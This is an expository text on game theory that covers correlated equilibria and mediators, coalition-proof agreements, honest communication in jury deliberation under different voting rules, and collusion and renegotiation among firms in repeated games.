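In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then yields $\frac{2}{3}\times 6+\frac{1}{3}\times 2$ on average and going straight yields $\frac{2}{3}\times 7$, both about 4.67. The drivers crash one time in nine in this equilibrium. If they instead tossed a coin publicly to decide who goes straight, each would get 4.5 on average.

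A mediator, a trusted party who privately recommends actions, can do better. She picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability, and tells each driver only his own move. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so he gets 7 if he obeys and 6 if he doesn't. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so he gets 4 on average if he obeys and 3.5 if he doesn't. Both therefore obey, and each averages $(6+2+7)/3=5$.

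Aumann introduced this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (1974). Let $p(r,s)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the action $r$ to player $i$ and the combination of actions $s$ to the others, and let $u_i$ be player $i$'s payoff. Under the definition used by Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommendation $r$ and every alternative $d$,

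$$\sum_{s} p(r,s)\,\bigl[u_i(r,s)-u_i(d,s)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

In a correlated equilibrium, nobody who knows only their own recommendation gains by disobeying it while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent. A and B's secret coin is also a correlated equilibrium of their game with C. The mediator tells A and B the same line and gives C an unrelated one.

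The drivers' arrangement works because a driver who hears "swerve" doesn't know what the other was told. If he learned that the other had also heard "swerve", he would go straight. The mediator can raise the average payoff to 5.25 by having both drivers swerve half the time and each driver swerve alone a quarter of the time. A driver who hears "swerve" then expects the same payoff whether he obeys or not, so he would disobey if the mediator chose joint swerving any more often.

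### Doing without the mediator

Two drivers alone can't replace the mediator by talking, because both hear every message. As Wang reports, Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that cheap talk between two players can only produce a mixture of Nash equilibria. In Chicken, no such mixture gives the pair a combined payoff above 9.33, while the mediator's first scheme gives them 10.

Two bystanders, Ivy and Omar, can do the mediator's job through private messages without either of them having all the information. Ivy numbers the three safe outcomes from 1 to 3 in a random order and privately tells each driver his own move for each number. Omar picks a number at random and privately tells both drivers. Each driver then looks up his move. Two of the three numbers on his list mean "swerve", and he can't tell for which of those two the other driver also swerves. Ivy doesn't know the number and Omar doesn't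 know the lists, so neither of them knows what the drivers will do.

Omar and Ivy still have to be honest, because Omar could cause a crash by giving the drivers different numbers and Ivy could send false lists. In most games everyone has a stake in the result, so the full constructions send information by several routes to expose a liar. Imre Bárány (1992) showed how four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, and Françoise Forges (1990) gave a method that also covers players with private information. Wang proposes a scheme for irrational probabilities, in which three players encode the recommendations and two others draw the random numbers.

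Ivy could also give driver 1 both lists. He would then always know the other driver's move and would go straight whenever the other was about to swerve. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) work out how many players a group needs to withstand such cooperation. Up to $k$ players may collude for gain, and up to $t$ others may do anything. The colluders must be unable to profit by deviating, even with the help of the $t$ others, and those $t$ must be unable to make anyone else worse off. The table gives a number of players $n$ that is enough, with an example for two colluders and one player who may do anything.

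| What the players have | Players needed | If $k=2$, $t=1$ | What talk achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels between every two players | $n>3k+3t$ | 10 | Replaces the mediator exactly |
| The same, with known payoffs and a way to punish | $n>2k+3t$ | 8 | Replaces her exactly, with no fixed limit on the rounds of talk |
| Private channels and an open channel | $n>2k+2t$ | 7 | Replaces her approximately |
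| Private channels and encryption | $n>k+3t$ | 6 | Replaces her approximately |
| The same, with a trusted directory of encryption keys | $n>k+t$ | 4 | Replaces her approximately |

"Approximately" means that a player may still gain by deviating, but the players can make the most she can gain as small as they like. A way to punish is a set of actions the honest players can take to leave every deviator worse off than if she had kept to the agreement.

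With $3k+3t$ or fewer players, no single method of talking works for every game regardless of the players' payoffs. Even players who know one another's payoffs will in some games need a punishment and a conversation with no fixed end. With $2k+3t$ or fewer, there are games in which private channels alone can't replace the mediator even approximately, and with $2k+2t$ or fewer, this is true even if an open channel is added. These are worst-case results. Each shows that a mediator can achieve something in some game that talk can't, but there may be many games in which a smaller group manages well without one.

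The factor of three comes from Byzantine agreement, a problem in computer science. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) describes a version in which soldiers must all attack or all retreat, though some of them may be traitors. Suppose the second of three soldiers tells the first to attack, while the third tells the first, "The second told me to retreat." The first can't tell whether the second gave two different orders or the third is lying. If the second had to speak on an open channel, everyone would hear the same order, which is why adding an open channel lowers the requirement.

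The conversation needs to have no fixed end because a known last round lets a player lie without being punished. Abraham and colleagues use a game in which three players hold pieces of a secret, which is either 0 or 1. A player gets 1 if everyone names the secret correctly, 2 if she is right but somebody else is wrong, and −3 if she is wrong herself. So each player wants to learn the secret and would rather the others didn't. If the talk has a known last round, there must be a round in which a player receives the final information she needs. Another player can send her something false in that round, still learn the secret herself, and collect 2. The victim finds out too late to punish her. If chance decides how long the talk goes on, nobody knows which round is decisive, and a lie in an earlier round brings punishment.

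Ben-Porath (2003) claimed that three players with a way to punish could always replace the mediator, but his method used a limited number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues showed that his proof fails because no method with such a limit works for every three-player game, although the claim is true without a limit on rounds. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) adds that a minor change repairs Ben-Porath's proof for four or more players.

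The same paper considers the case where players must have good reason to keep to the plan even after someone has departed from it, which rules out empty threats. More than $3k$ players are still enough if some collude but none behave arbitrarily. If there is no limit on how long messages can take to arrive, the group needs more than $4k$ players, because nobody can tell a silent player from one whose message is late.

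### Agreements that a pair would break

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her choice alone, but several players might gain by changing together. In a three-player version of a game from *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, each player chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more choose 1, those who chose 1 get 1 each, and anyone who chose 0 gets −1. All three choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if two players switch together, they get 1 each and the third gets −1. Neither of the two will then break the agreement, because her payoff would drop from 1 to 0.

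If the third player learns of the deal before she chooses, she will also choose 1, and all three will get 1, the best outcome for everyone. If the other two keep the deal secret, she will still choose 0 and lose 1, so the deal exploits her.

In a strong equilibrium, which Aumann proposed in 1959, no group of players of any size can change its actions together so that all its members gain. Many games have no such equilibrium, and Moreno and Wooders (1998) give the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Susan and Roberto each get 6 when both make low effort and would each get 7 if both switched to high effort, so low effort is not a strong equilibrium. High effort is not one either, because either of them would get 8 by switching to low effort alone.

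Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, count only side deals that are themselves self-enforcing, since it seems odd to reject the low-effort equilibrium because of a deal that neither player would keep. Their test starts with single players and builds up to larger groups. A single player's plan passes if it is her best response to the others. A larger group's agreement passes if every smaller group within it would keep to its own part, and no other agreement with this property is better for all the members. An agreement among all the players that passes is coalition-proof. Low effort in the Prisoner's Dilemma is coalition-proof, but choosing 0 in the three-player game isn't, because the pair's deal is self-enforcing.

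The game between A, B and C has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. If A and B always take the line that C has prepared for, they can agree to switch together and win every time. If all three choose by separate coin tosses, A and B can agree to take the first line together, which raises their chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2 while C still tosses a coin. Neither would break that agreement, because they always lose if their lines differ. C would then want to prepare for the first line, A and B would want to switch to the second, and so on.

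Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue that players who can talk beforehand can also link their random choices, so both the agreements and the side deals should allow for this. Their main example is a version of the A, B and C game played with pennies. If A and B succeed, they win 1 each and C loses 2. Otherwise, they lose 1 each and C wins 2. If everyone randomises separately, A and B lose 0.5 each on average. If A and B use the secret coin, they break even on average, and no coalition can improve on that for all its members, because C can gain only when A and B lose. The secret coin is therefore the stable arrangement, although no Nash equilibrium could provide it. Moreno and Wooders later tested this prediction on people in a laboratory.

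A coalition's strength also depends on when its members can talk. Abraham and colleagues give an example with four players. Player 1 sees how a coin landed. Players 3 and 4 can't see it, and each can either guess the result or pass. A correct guess earns 5, a wrong one loses 5, and passing earns 1. Players 1 and 2 receive the same payoff as either player 3 or player 4, depending on a second coin that only player 2 sees. A blind guess earns 0 on average, so everyone is content for players 3 and 4 to pass. But if player 1 can send player 3 a single private message saying how the first coin landed, player 3 gets 5 instead of 1, and players 1 and 2 get an average of 3 instead of 1. A plan made before the coins are tossed can't achieve this, because player 1 doesn't yet know the result.

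### Whether the coalition can trust itself

Private promises between A and B are cheap talk, just like their public statements. A private channel may therefore seem unable to help a coalition, for the same reason that talk often fails elsewhere.

This is wrong for A and B. Suppose their coin has landed heads, and B expects A to take the first line. If A does, they win half the time, and if A doesn't, they are certain to lose, so A's promise is self-committing. Unlike the promise of Aumann's hunter, it is also self-signalling, because if A meant to take the second line, A would want B to know. B had no reason to doubt A on the open channel either, but C believed A too, which was the problem. A's promise is credible because A and B share an interest, and the private channel keeps it secret from C.

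If the members of a group have no interest in keeping an agreement, making it in secret doesn't give them one. Susan and Roberto would break a private promise as readily as a public one, and so would the engineer and the accountant who planned a joint lie to the council. Coalition-proofness already accounts for the fact that promises aren't binding, since it ignores every side deal that the members would want to break.

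The same weakness can protect a coalition from bribery. In the version with pennies, suppose C offers A 1.5 to play differently from B. A would lose 1 in the game and end up with 0.5, C would win 2 and keep 0.5, and both would do better than breaking even. But if C pays in advance, A does best to keep the money and stick with B. If C promises to pay afterwards, she has no reason to pay once the game is over. The bribe needs a contract or the prospect of meeting again, while the alliance between A and B needs neither.

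Members of a coalition may want to exchange information as well as promises. The drivers in Chicken, for example, might tell each other what the mediator recommended. Each would like the other to believe that he was told "straight", because the other would then swerve, so neither should believe the claim. But if they could show each other the mediator's messages, a driver who saw that the other had been told "swerve" would go straight, and the mediator's plan would fail. *Correlated equilibria, incomplete information and coalitional deviations* studies coalitions that can share their recommendations credibly, and finds that even a two-player game may then have no coalition-proof correlated equilibrium. A mediator therefore has to consider whether the players can prove what she told them, as well as whether they can talk.

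All of this assumes that the members of a coalition choose for themselves. Abraham and colleagues also consider a coalition controlled by one player, who may have hijacked several computers on a network or be able to threaten the other members. Such a player doesn't need promises, and she can sacrifice one member for another's benefit. If one person controlled both Susan and Roberto and cared only about Roberto's payoff, she would have Susan work hard and Roberto slack, for a payoff of 8 instead of 6. Low effort by both is coalition-proof, but she would still gain by deviating from it. Abraham and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, strong resilience, under which no coalition of up to $k$ players can improve the payoff of even one member, even if the other members lose. The thresholds for replacing a mediator are the same under this test, where $k$ is now the number of players one person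 may control.

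## Discussion before a vote

Even when all the members of a committee want the right decision, some of them may vote against what they privately believe.

Suppose three jurors are trying a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each has a private signal, an impression of the evidence that is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All three want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. If each votes according to her own signal and the majority decides, the verdict is right with probability $0.7^3+3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3=0.784$.

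### Voting against one's own signal

Now suppose the jury convicts only if all three vote to convict. The vote of a juror with an innocent signal makes a difference only if the other two vote to convict. If they vote by their signals, their two votes mean two guilty signals against her innocent one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 0.7. She should therefore vote to convict. But the others can reason the same way, and if everyone always votes to convict, the votes carry no information.

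In the equilibrium between these extremes, a juror with an innocent signal votes to convict about 31 per cent of the time. The jury convicts 14 per cent of innocent defendants, compared with 3 per cent if every juror voted according to her signal. It also acquits half of the guilty, so its verdict is right only 68 per cent of the time. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many people voted to convict under unanimity when their private information pointed to innocence.

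With three jurors, unanimity still protects the innocent better than majority rule, which convicts 22 per cent of them. But Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that unanimity can convict more of the innocent and acquit more of the guilty than majority rule does. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen cautions that the model is abstract, is not meant to describe how people reason, and leaves out the jury's discussion.

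### Honest straw polls

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds discussion in the form of a straw poll. Before the real vote, the jurors simultaneously say "guilty" or "innocent", and everyone sees the result. If all three have the same aim, none has a reason to lie, since a lie could only lead the others away from the verdict she wants. They then all vote for the verdict that most of the signals favour, which is right with probability 0.784 under any voting rule.

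Coughlan also considered mistrials. Suppose the jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split vote leads to a new trial with new jurors at no cost. If everyone votes by her signal, the eventual verdict is right with probability $0.343/(0.343+0.027)$, or about 0.93, and takes 2.7 trials on average to reach. If a juror has an innocent signal and her two colleagues vote to convict, joining them would produce a verdict that is right with probability 0.7, so she does better to force a new trial. Coughlan concluded that with either mistrials or discussion, unanimity performs better than any alternative rule. In this example only mistrials give it an advantage, because an honest straw poll leads to the right verdict with probability 0.784 under any rule.

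Honesty is harder to sustain when jurors disagree about how much evidence a conviction requires. Call a juror a dove if she would convict only when all three signals point to guilt, and a hawk if one guilty signal is enough for her. Suppose a jury has two doves and one hawk, everyone knows this, and the hawk privately receives an innocent signal. Under either unanimity or majority rule, her report matters only if both doves have guilty signals. In that case she wants a conviction, so she says "guilty". Coughlan showed that when jurors know they differ in this way, no voting rule makes everyone honest in the straw poll.

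That result depends partly on treating evidence as a count of signals for and against. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013), members also care whether their pieces of information are consistent with one another. They can then share all their information honestly, even though they may still disagree afterwards.

### Not knowing what the others want

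Jurors may also be honest if they are unsure of one another's aims, as Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) show in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*. In their example, each of three jurors is a dove with probability $q$ and a hawk otherwise, and knows only her own type. Suppose the majority decides, and a hawk with an innocent signal expects the others to report honestly. Her report can change the verdict in two cases:

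| The other two jurors | Probability, given her signal | If she falsely says "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Both doves with guilty signals | $q^2p(1-p)$ | They convict, as she wants |
| Both hawks with innocent signals | $(1-q)^2[p^3+(1-p)^3]$ | They convict, although she wants to acquit |

Here $p$ is the probability that a signal is right. If $p=0.7$ and $q=1/2$, the first case has a probability of about 5 per cent and the second about 9 per cent, so she tells the truth. A dove with a guilty signal faces the opposite temptation but tells the truth for the same reason. Both are honest as long as $q$ is between about 0.43 and 0.57. If signals are right 90 per cent of the time, the range widens to 0.26–0.74, because a juror with an accurate signal expects the others to have seen the same thing.

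Under unanimity, uncertainty about aims doesn't stop the hawk from lying. If she says "guilty" and then learns that the other two signals are innocent, she can still vote to acquit, so the lie does her no harm. The lie changes the verdict only when both others have guilty signals and at least one of them is a dove, and in that case she wants a conviction.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove this for committees of any size that choose between the status quo and one alternative. They assume that every combination of aims and signals is possible, that some evidence would persuade everyone to change the status quo, and that members agree which way each piece of evidence points. They also exclude votes that a member could never gain by casting. Under unanimity, full honesty is an equilibrium only if the members would always agree once they had shared everything. Such committees can also be honest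 under any other threshold. Assuming that everyone reads evidence the same way makes honest discussion easier, which strengthens a result about when honesty fails. They acknowledge that this assumption is generous, since people tend to see what they hope to see.

The theory also gives a reason not to make members declare their leanings before they discuss the facts. A declaration may help listeners discount what a biased member says, but it also removes the uncertainty about leanings that made her honest.

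In this example, the unanimity rule would no longer stop jurors from sharing everything if they could show their signals instead of just describing them. A hawk couldn't show a guilty signal she didn't have, and the others would take her silence to mean "innocent". A dove could safely show a guilty signal because she could still block the conviction.

### When the voting rule stops mattering

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) go beyond the straw poll and allow any number of rounds of public or private messages before the vote. They find that every voting threshold from two votes to one short of unanimity then has the same set of equilibrium outcomes, whatever the members know or want.

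In their example, each of four jurors has a signal that is right with probability 3/4. Two jurors convict if guilt is at least 40 per cent likely, and the other two need 60 per cent. One plan is to convict whenever at least two of the first three jurors have guilty signals. If two votes are enough to convict, the jurors can carry out this plan without talking. The first three vote by their signals, and the fourth, who needs 60 per cent, always votes to acquit. If three votes are needed, the fourth would always have to vote to convict. But when her own signal is innocent, her vote would matter only if exactly two of the others had guilty signals. Guilt would then be 50 per cent likely, so she would vote to acquit instead.

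If the jurors can talk before voting, they can report their signals to a mediator, who works out the verdict under the plan and tells everyone to vote for it. Since all four vote the same way, no juror can change the verdict by voting differently, whether conviction takes two votes or three. The voting rule therefore doesn't affect whether they follow the mediator's instruction or report their signals honestly. The same argument applies to any outcome possible under one of these rules.

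The jurors can replace the mediator with one round of public announcements, even for a plan that leaves the verdict partly to chance. For such a plan, two jurors announce random numbers along with their signals, and the group combines the numbers so that neither juror alone can control the result.

Unanimity allows fewer outcomes because a single juror can still block a conviction, so every juror must prefer to convict given what she has learned.

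Committees may reach different outcomes under different voting rules even when the rules share the same set of possible outcomes. Gerardi and Yariv give the example of twelve jurors with no private information, nine of whom prefer to acquit. A unanimous vote to convict is an equilibrium if conviction requires anywhere from two to eleven votes, since no juror can change the result alone. But if jurors never vote for a verdict they are certain to dislike, the jury convicts only if conviction requires three votes or fewer. They also show that their equivalence result still holds under a restriction of this sort if the others' information could always change a juror's mind and her own information sometimes matters. Jacob Goeree and Yariv later tested the effect of discussion in a laboratory.

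The equivalence also assumes that jurors change their votes one at a time. If they can form a coalition, the voting rule matters again. Suppose the four have openly announced their signals, and two of the first three signals point to guilt while the fourth points to innocence. The two jurors who need 60 per cent to convict would then prefer to acquit. If they privately agree to switch together, they can block a conviction that needs three votes but not one that needs two.

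### A bloc of two

The three jurors in the earlier example decide by majority and are right with probability 0.784. If two of them privately agree to vote as a bloc, the third juror's vote never makes a difference. When the two jurors' signals match, they vote that way, and when the signals differ, they toss a coin to decide their shared vote. Both signals are right with probability 0.49 and they differ with probability 0.42, so the verdict is right with probability $0.49+0.42/2=0.70$, no better than one juror deciding alone.

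The whole loss comes from the cases in which the two jurors disagree. If they had split their votes, the third juror would have decided the verdict, and she is right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the coin. Accuracy would return to 0.784 if the two still compared signals but voted on opposite sides whenever their signals differed, so the private conversation does no damage by itself.

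Two jurors who agreed to vote together and settle disagreements by coin toss would not keep the agreement if they cared only about the right verdict. The one who lost the toss would do better to vote by her own signal and let the third juror decide. The two would keep voting together only if they wanted something else, such as being on the winning side, or if someone else controlled their votes. If they have privately agreed on one verdict regardless of the evidence, the jury is right only half the time.

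A secret bloc also misleads anyone who judges a verdict by its margin. *When Consensus Acquits* considers a panel of judges that may defer to a dominant member or take orders from someone who wants a conviction. Suppose all three members of a panel are under orders to convict with probability 0.2, and otherwise vote by signals that are right with probability 0.7. A 3–0 vote to convict then means the defendant is guilty with probability 0.68. After a 2–1 vote to convict, the probability is higher, at 0.70, because a panel under orders would not have split.

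### Talking among the like-minded

Private discussion can also bring out information that members would not share honestly in front of everyone. *Subgroup deliberation and voting* (Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran, 2015) compares three procedures for a jury of hawks and doves that needs a unanimous vote to convict. The jurors can vote without talking, hold one open straw poll first, or hold separate polls among the hawks and among the doves first. Everyone knows who is a hawk and who is a dove.

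Suppose there are five hawks, who vote to convict if guilt is at least 20 per cent likely, and two doves, who need 80 per cent. Signals are again right with probability 0.7. In the open poll, all the hawks say "guilty" whatever their signals, so the doves ignore what they say. The jury convicts if both doves have guilty signals.

In a separate poll, the hawks have no reason to lie to one another, because they all want the same verdict on the same evidence. If the poll shows that all five have innocent signals, guilt is only 7 per cent likely even if both doves have guilty signals, so the hawks vote to acquit. The doves still vote to convict only if both their signals are guilty.

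| Procedure | Guilty defendants the jury convicts | Innocent defendants the jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, or one open poll | 49% | 9% |
| Separate polls | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Honest pooling of all seven signals | 65% | 3% |

With the separate polls, fewer innocent defendants are convicted and hardly any more guilty ones are acquitted, and both groups prefer this result. When there are more doves, an open poll can also improve on voting without talk, because it lets the doves pool their signals.

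The last row shows how much is lost between the subgroups. The doves never learn how many hawks have guilty signals, and the hawks learn about the doves' signals only by assuming that their own votes are decisive. Even the hawks would be better off if everyone pooled their signals honestly and the doves convicted on five guilty signals out of seven. But that would not be an equilibrium, because a hawk with an innocent signal would misreport it. Her report would matter only if exactly four of the other six signals were guilty. In that case she would put the chance of guilt at 70 per cent and say "guilty" to get the conviction.

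Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran find that, for both groups, separate polls do at least as well as the open poll, which does at least as well as no talk. They assume that the groups' standards are far enough apart, that each group would sometimes convict and sometimes acquit on its own information, and that doves convict only if guilt is more likely than not. They call the ranking of separate talk over open talk "very tentative" but are much more confident that talk helps. They consider only simple strategies, which leave the hawks' information unused in the open poll. A more complicated open discussion might make use of some of it.

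### When a caucus helps

A caucus, in which some members confer before the whole committee votes, is most useful when its members share an aim but the rest of the committee would not believe them. It also matters that the caucus can't decide the vote alone. In Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran's model, the conditions for honest talk within subgroups are the same under any rule that requires votes from both groups to convict. In the seven-juror example, such a rule requires at least six votes. If five were enough, the hawks could convict without either dove, and the doves' signals would no longer constrain them.

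Separate caucuses can do harm when jurors would have been honest in an open discussion. Suppose there are three jurors, the majority rules, and each juror is equally likely to be a hawk or a dove. In an open discussion, all three would share their signals truthfully. Sorting them into caucuses by their leanings would reveal their preferences, and a hawk in a jury with two doves would start to lie. Even if nobody learned the others' preferences, replacing the open discussion with caucuses would keep some signals from some of the voters.

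A caucus that binds its members to vote together can give a few people control of a much larger committee. Five members who are each right with probability 0.7, and who vote independently by majority, reach the right decision with probability 0.837. If three of them agree to vote as the majority of the three prefers, the probability falls to 0.784. If two of those three have privately agreed to vote together inside the caucus, tossing a coin when they differ, it falls to 0.70.

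## Talk in repeated games

Susan and Roberto would break their promises of high effort, and C had no reason to pay the bribe she offered A, because they all played only once. People who will play again can respond later to what others do now, so they may have reason to keep promises they would break in a single game.

### The threat behind a promise

Suppose two firms each set a high or low price every month and see each other's price at the end of the month. Each cell gives firm 1's profit first.

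| | Firm 2: high price | Firm 2: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: high price** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1: low price** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Played for a single month, this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both firms charge the low price. In the repeated version, the firms play every month with no fixed end. The discount factor $\delta$ is what a profit of 1 next month is worth today. A low $\delta$ can mean that the firms are impatient or that the game may well end before next month.

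The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the grim strategy, which here means charging the high price until either firm has charged the low one, and the low price forever after. A firm that undercuts gets 5 once and then 1 a month. It does at least as well to keep the high price if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 1/2$. Undercutting gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later month, so the later months together must count for at least as much as the present one. The threat is credible, because a firm that expects its rival to charge the low price forever can do no better than charge it too.

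This arrangement collapses if the firms know which month is the last. In that month there is no future to protect, so both firms undercut. Nothing they do in the month before can change that, so they undercut then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The reasoning fails if nobody knows which month will be the last, or if the final game has several equilibria. Suppose the firms finish with the Stag Hunt in which a shared stag is worth 10 and a hare 3. They can agree to hunt stag if neither has undercut, and hare otherwise. A patient firm then won't undercut, because it would gain 2 earlier but lose 7 at the end.

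### Choosing a plan

Even patient firms may never cooperate, since charging the low price forever is still an equilibrium. They could also take turns undercutting each other, or start a price war every December. Game theorists call results showing that many such patterns can be equilibria folk theorems. Rasmusen's *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (1992) shows that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, almost any behaviour is consistent with equilibrium, even if every threat has to be credible.

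Talk can help the firms settle on one plan. The plan needs both a promise to charge the high price and a shared understanding of what will happen if a firm breaks it. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), people talked before playing a game of this type, and credible threats to punish cheating increased collusion more than any other message. A well-known custom could also help firms settle on a plan, without any talk.

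### When nobody can see who cheated

Talk is more useful when firms can give customers secret discounts. Each firm then sees only its own sales, which fall when a rival undercuts it but also when demand is weak. After a bad month, one firm may suspect its rival while the rival doesn't know anything is wrong. The suspicious firm also has little reason to start a price war. If it believes its rival is keeping to the agreement, it must attribute the bad month to weak demand, and a price war would only cost it money. But if neither firm ever reacts to bad sales, both can undercut safely.

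If the firms announce what they have seen, they all hear the same announcements and can agree on when to punish. They still need a reason to be honest. Compte (1998) points out in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* that a player doesn't want to trigger a sanction that will hurt him too. So a firm whose report of bad sales would start a price war will say that sales were fine.

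A third firm makes honest reporting easier. Suppose A, B and C each earn 3 a month at high prices, and a firm that secretly undercuts gains 2. Each firm can count the customers it has lost to each rival. The count looks suspicious nine months in ten if that rival has undercut, and one month in ten if it hasn't. When B reports a suspicious count for A, A pays 1.5 to C the next month, and when C reports one, A pays 1.5 to B. The same rule applies when B or C is the suspect.

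No firm's report affects its own payments, so none has a reason to lie. Undercutting raises A's expected fines from 0.3 to 2.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, that increase costs A 2.16, more than the 2 it gains by undercutting. False alarms cost an honest firm nothing on average, because it receives as much in fines as it pays. Everyone can see whether A pays, so the threat of a permanent price war can enforce the fines. With only two firms, a fine would have to go either to the accuser, who would then always accuse, or to nobody, in which case every false alarm would waste money.

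*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) constructs equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and uses them to prove folk theorems. Compte proves a folk theorem for three or more players, and notes that they may be able to catch a cheat without a report from everyone. He finds no similar result for two players, but shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

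Compte also finds that players can save money by delaying their reports. Suppose a price war is the only punishment and there is no discounting. If one suspicious month starts a war, undercutting raises the risk of war by 80 percentage points, so the war must cost 2.5 to deter a gain of 2. False alarms then waste 0.25 a month. If the firms instead report every two months, and fight only when both months looked suspicious, undercutting once raises the risk from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. The war must now cost 25, but false alarms are so rare that they waste only 0.125 a month. The firms must keep the first month's observations private until the end of the second, because a firm that knew the first month had looked normal could undercut in the second without risking a war.

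### Collusion that needs talk

The firms in these schemes talk, but they might have been able to collude without talking. Antitrust laws restrict communication between firms on the premise that less talk means less collusion. Awaya and Krishna call the link between communication and cooperation self-evident but hard to establish formally. Their earlier paper *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) established it for a cartel, giving conditions under which nearly perfect collusion is possible with cheap talk but not without it.

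Their mechanism relies on the correlation between firms' sales. Suppose that the two firms from the table can't see each other's prices, and that large swings in demand hide the average profits shown there. If both charge the high price, each has good sales half the time, and their sales match (both good or both poor) in 90 per cent of months. If one undercuts, the other's chance of good sales falls only to 49 per cent, but their sales are no longer related. At the end of each month, both firms announce "good" or "poor" at the same time. If the announcements match, they keep the high price. If not, they charge the low price forever.

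A firm that has kept the high price tells the truth, because its own sales are the best predictor of what its rival will say. After undercutting, a firm's sales no longer help it predict this, so its best option is to say "poor", which matches the rival's announcement 51 per cent of the time. Undercutting therefore raises the risk of a price war from 10 per cent to 49 per cent, even though nobody can see the price cut or check the announcements. With a discount factor of 0.8, the firms average 2.43 a month if they keep to the plan, and a firm that undercuts once averages 2.38.

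Suppose instead that the firms can't talk, and one of them undercuts every month. Each month of undercutting shifts the other firm's chance of good sales by at most one percentage point, so the chance that it has led the other firm to change its price after $t$ months is at most $t$ per cent. With a discount factor of 0.8, that chance averages at most 4 per cent over the whole game. The undercutter loses 4 whenever its rival switches from the high price to the low one, so its average loss is at most 0.16 a month. But it gains at least 1 in every month in which it would otherwise have charged the high price. In any equilibrium without talk, each firm can therefore charge the high price at most 16 per cent of the time, with later months counting for less. Each month in which a firm charges the high price adds at most 3 to the firms' joint profit, so they average at most 1.48 each.

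If their sales matched 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, talk would raise the average to 2.92, while the limit on silent profits would stay at 1.48. The advantage disappears if an undercutter can still predict its rival's sales, because it can then match the rival's announcement. The argument also holds only for a fixed discount factor. As $\delta$ approaches 1, even tiny changes in the rival's behaviour add up, and the limit on silent profits no longer binds.

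### Agreeing to forgive

Talk can also weaken a threat if the firms keep talking after a breach. Under the grim strategy, both firms earn 1 every month after a breach, when they could earn 3. The offender can propose forgetting the breach, and the victim gains by agreeing. But if both firms expect this from the start, either can earn 5 by undercutting and lose nothing afterwards, so the original agreement fails.

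Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore ask which threats the players would still want to carry out if they could talk again. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it prescribes after one history is worse for both players than a future it prescribes after another. The grim strategy fails this test because its punishment gives each firm 1 a month, while cooperation gives each firm 3.

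A punishment that rewards the victim can survive renegotiation. Suppose the offender must charge the high price for one month while the victim charges the low one, after which both return to the high price. The victim gets 5 that month instead of 3, so she has no reason to forgive the offender. The offender accepts the punishment if getting 0 now and 3 next month is at least as good as getting 1 now and being punished next month, which requires $3\delta \ge 1$. To deter the original breach, two months at 3 must be worth at least as much as 5 followed by 0, which requires $3+3\delta \ge 5$, or $\delta \ge 2/3$.

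That is stricter than the grim strategy's threshold of 1/2, but a longer penance can lower the requirement to 1/2. The firms can toss a coin in public after each month of penance and end it only on heads. At a discount factor of 1/2, this penance is exactly as bad for the offender as a permanent price war.

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) disproved this by using punishments that benefit the punisher. In their reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin confirmed that the possibility of renegotiation doesn't change the range of discount factors that sustain cooperation in this game.

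Other games offer no such convenient punishment. If all customers buy from the cheaper firm, an offender can respond to almost any price the victim sets by charging slightly less. Farrell and Maskin find that even very patient firms can then share the full monopoly profit only if each gets almost a third of it. They also study a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1 and both players get nothing after a tie. Taking turns to win would give each player about 1/2, but only the one-shot equilibrium, worth 1/3 each, is weakly renegotiation-proof. The offender can get at least as much as the punisher whatever the punisher does, so any punishment hurts both players.

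Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to a step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired the proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The penance calculation doesn't rely on that proof.

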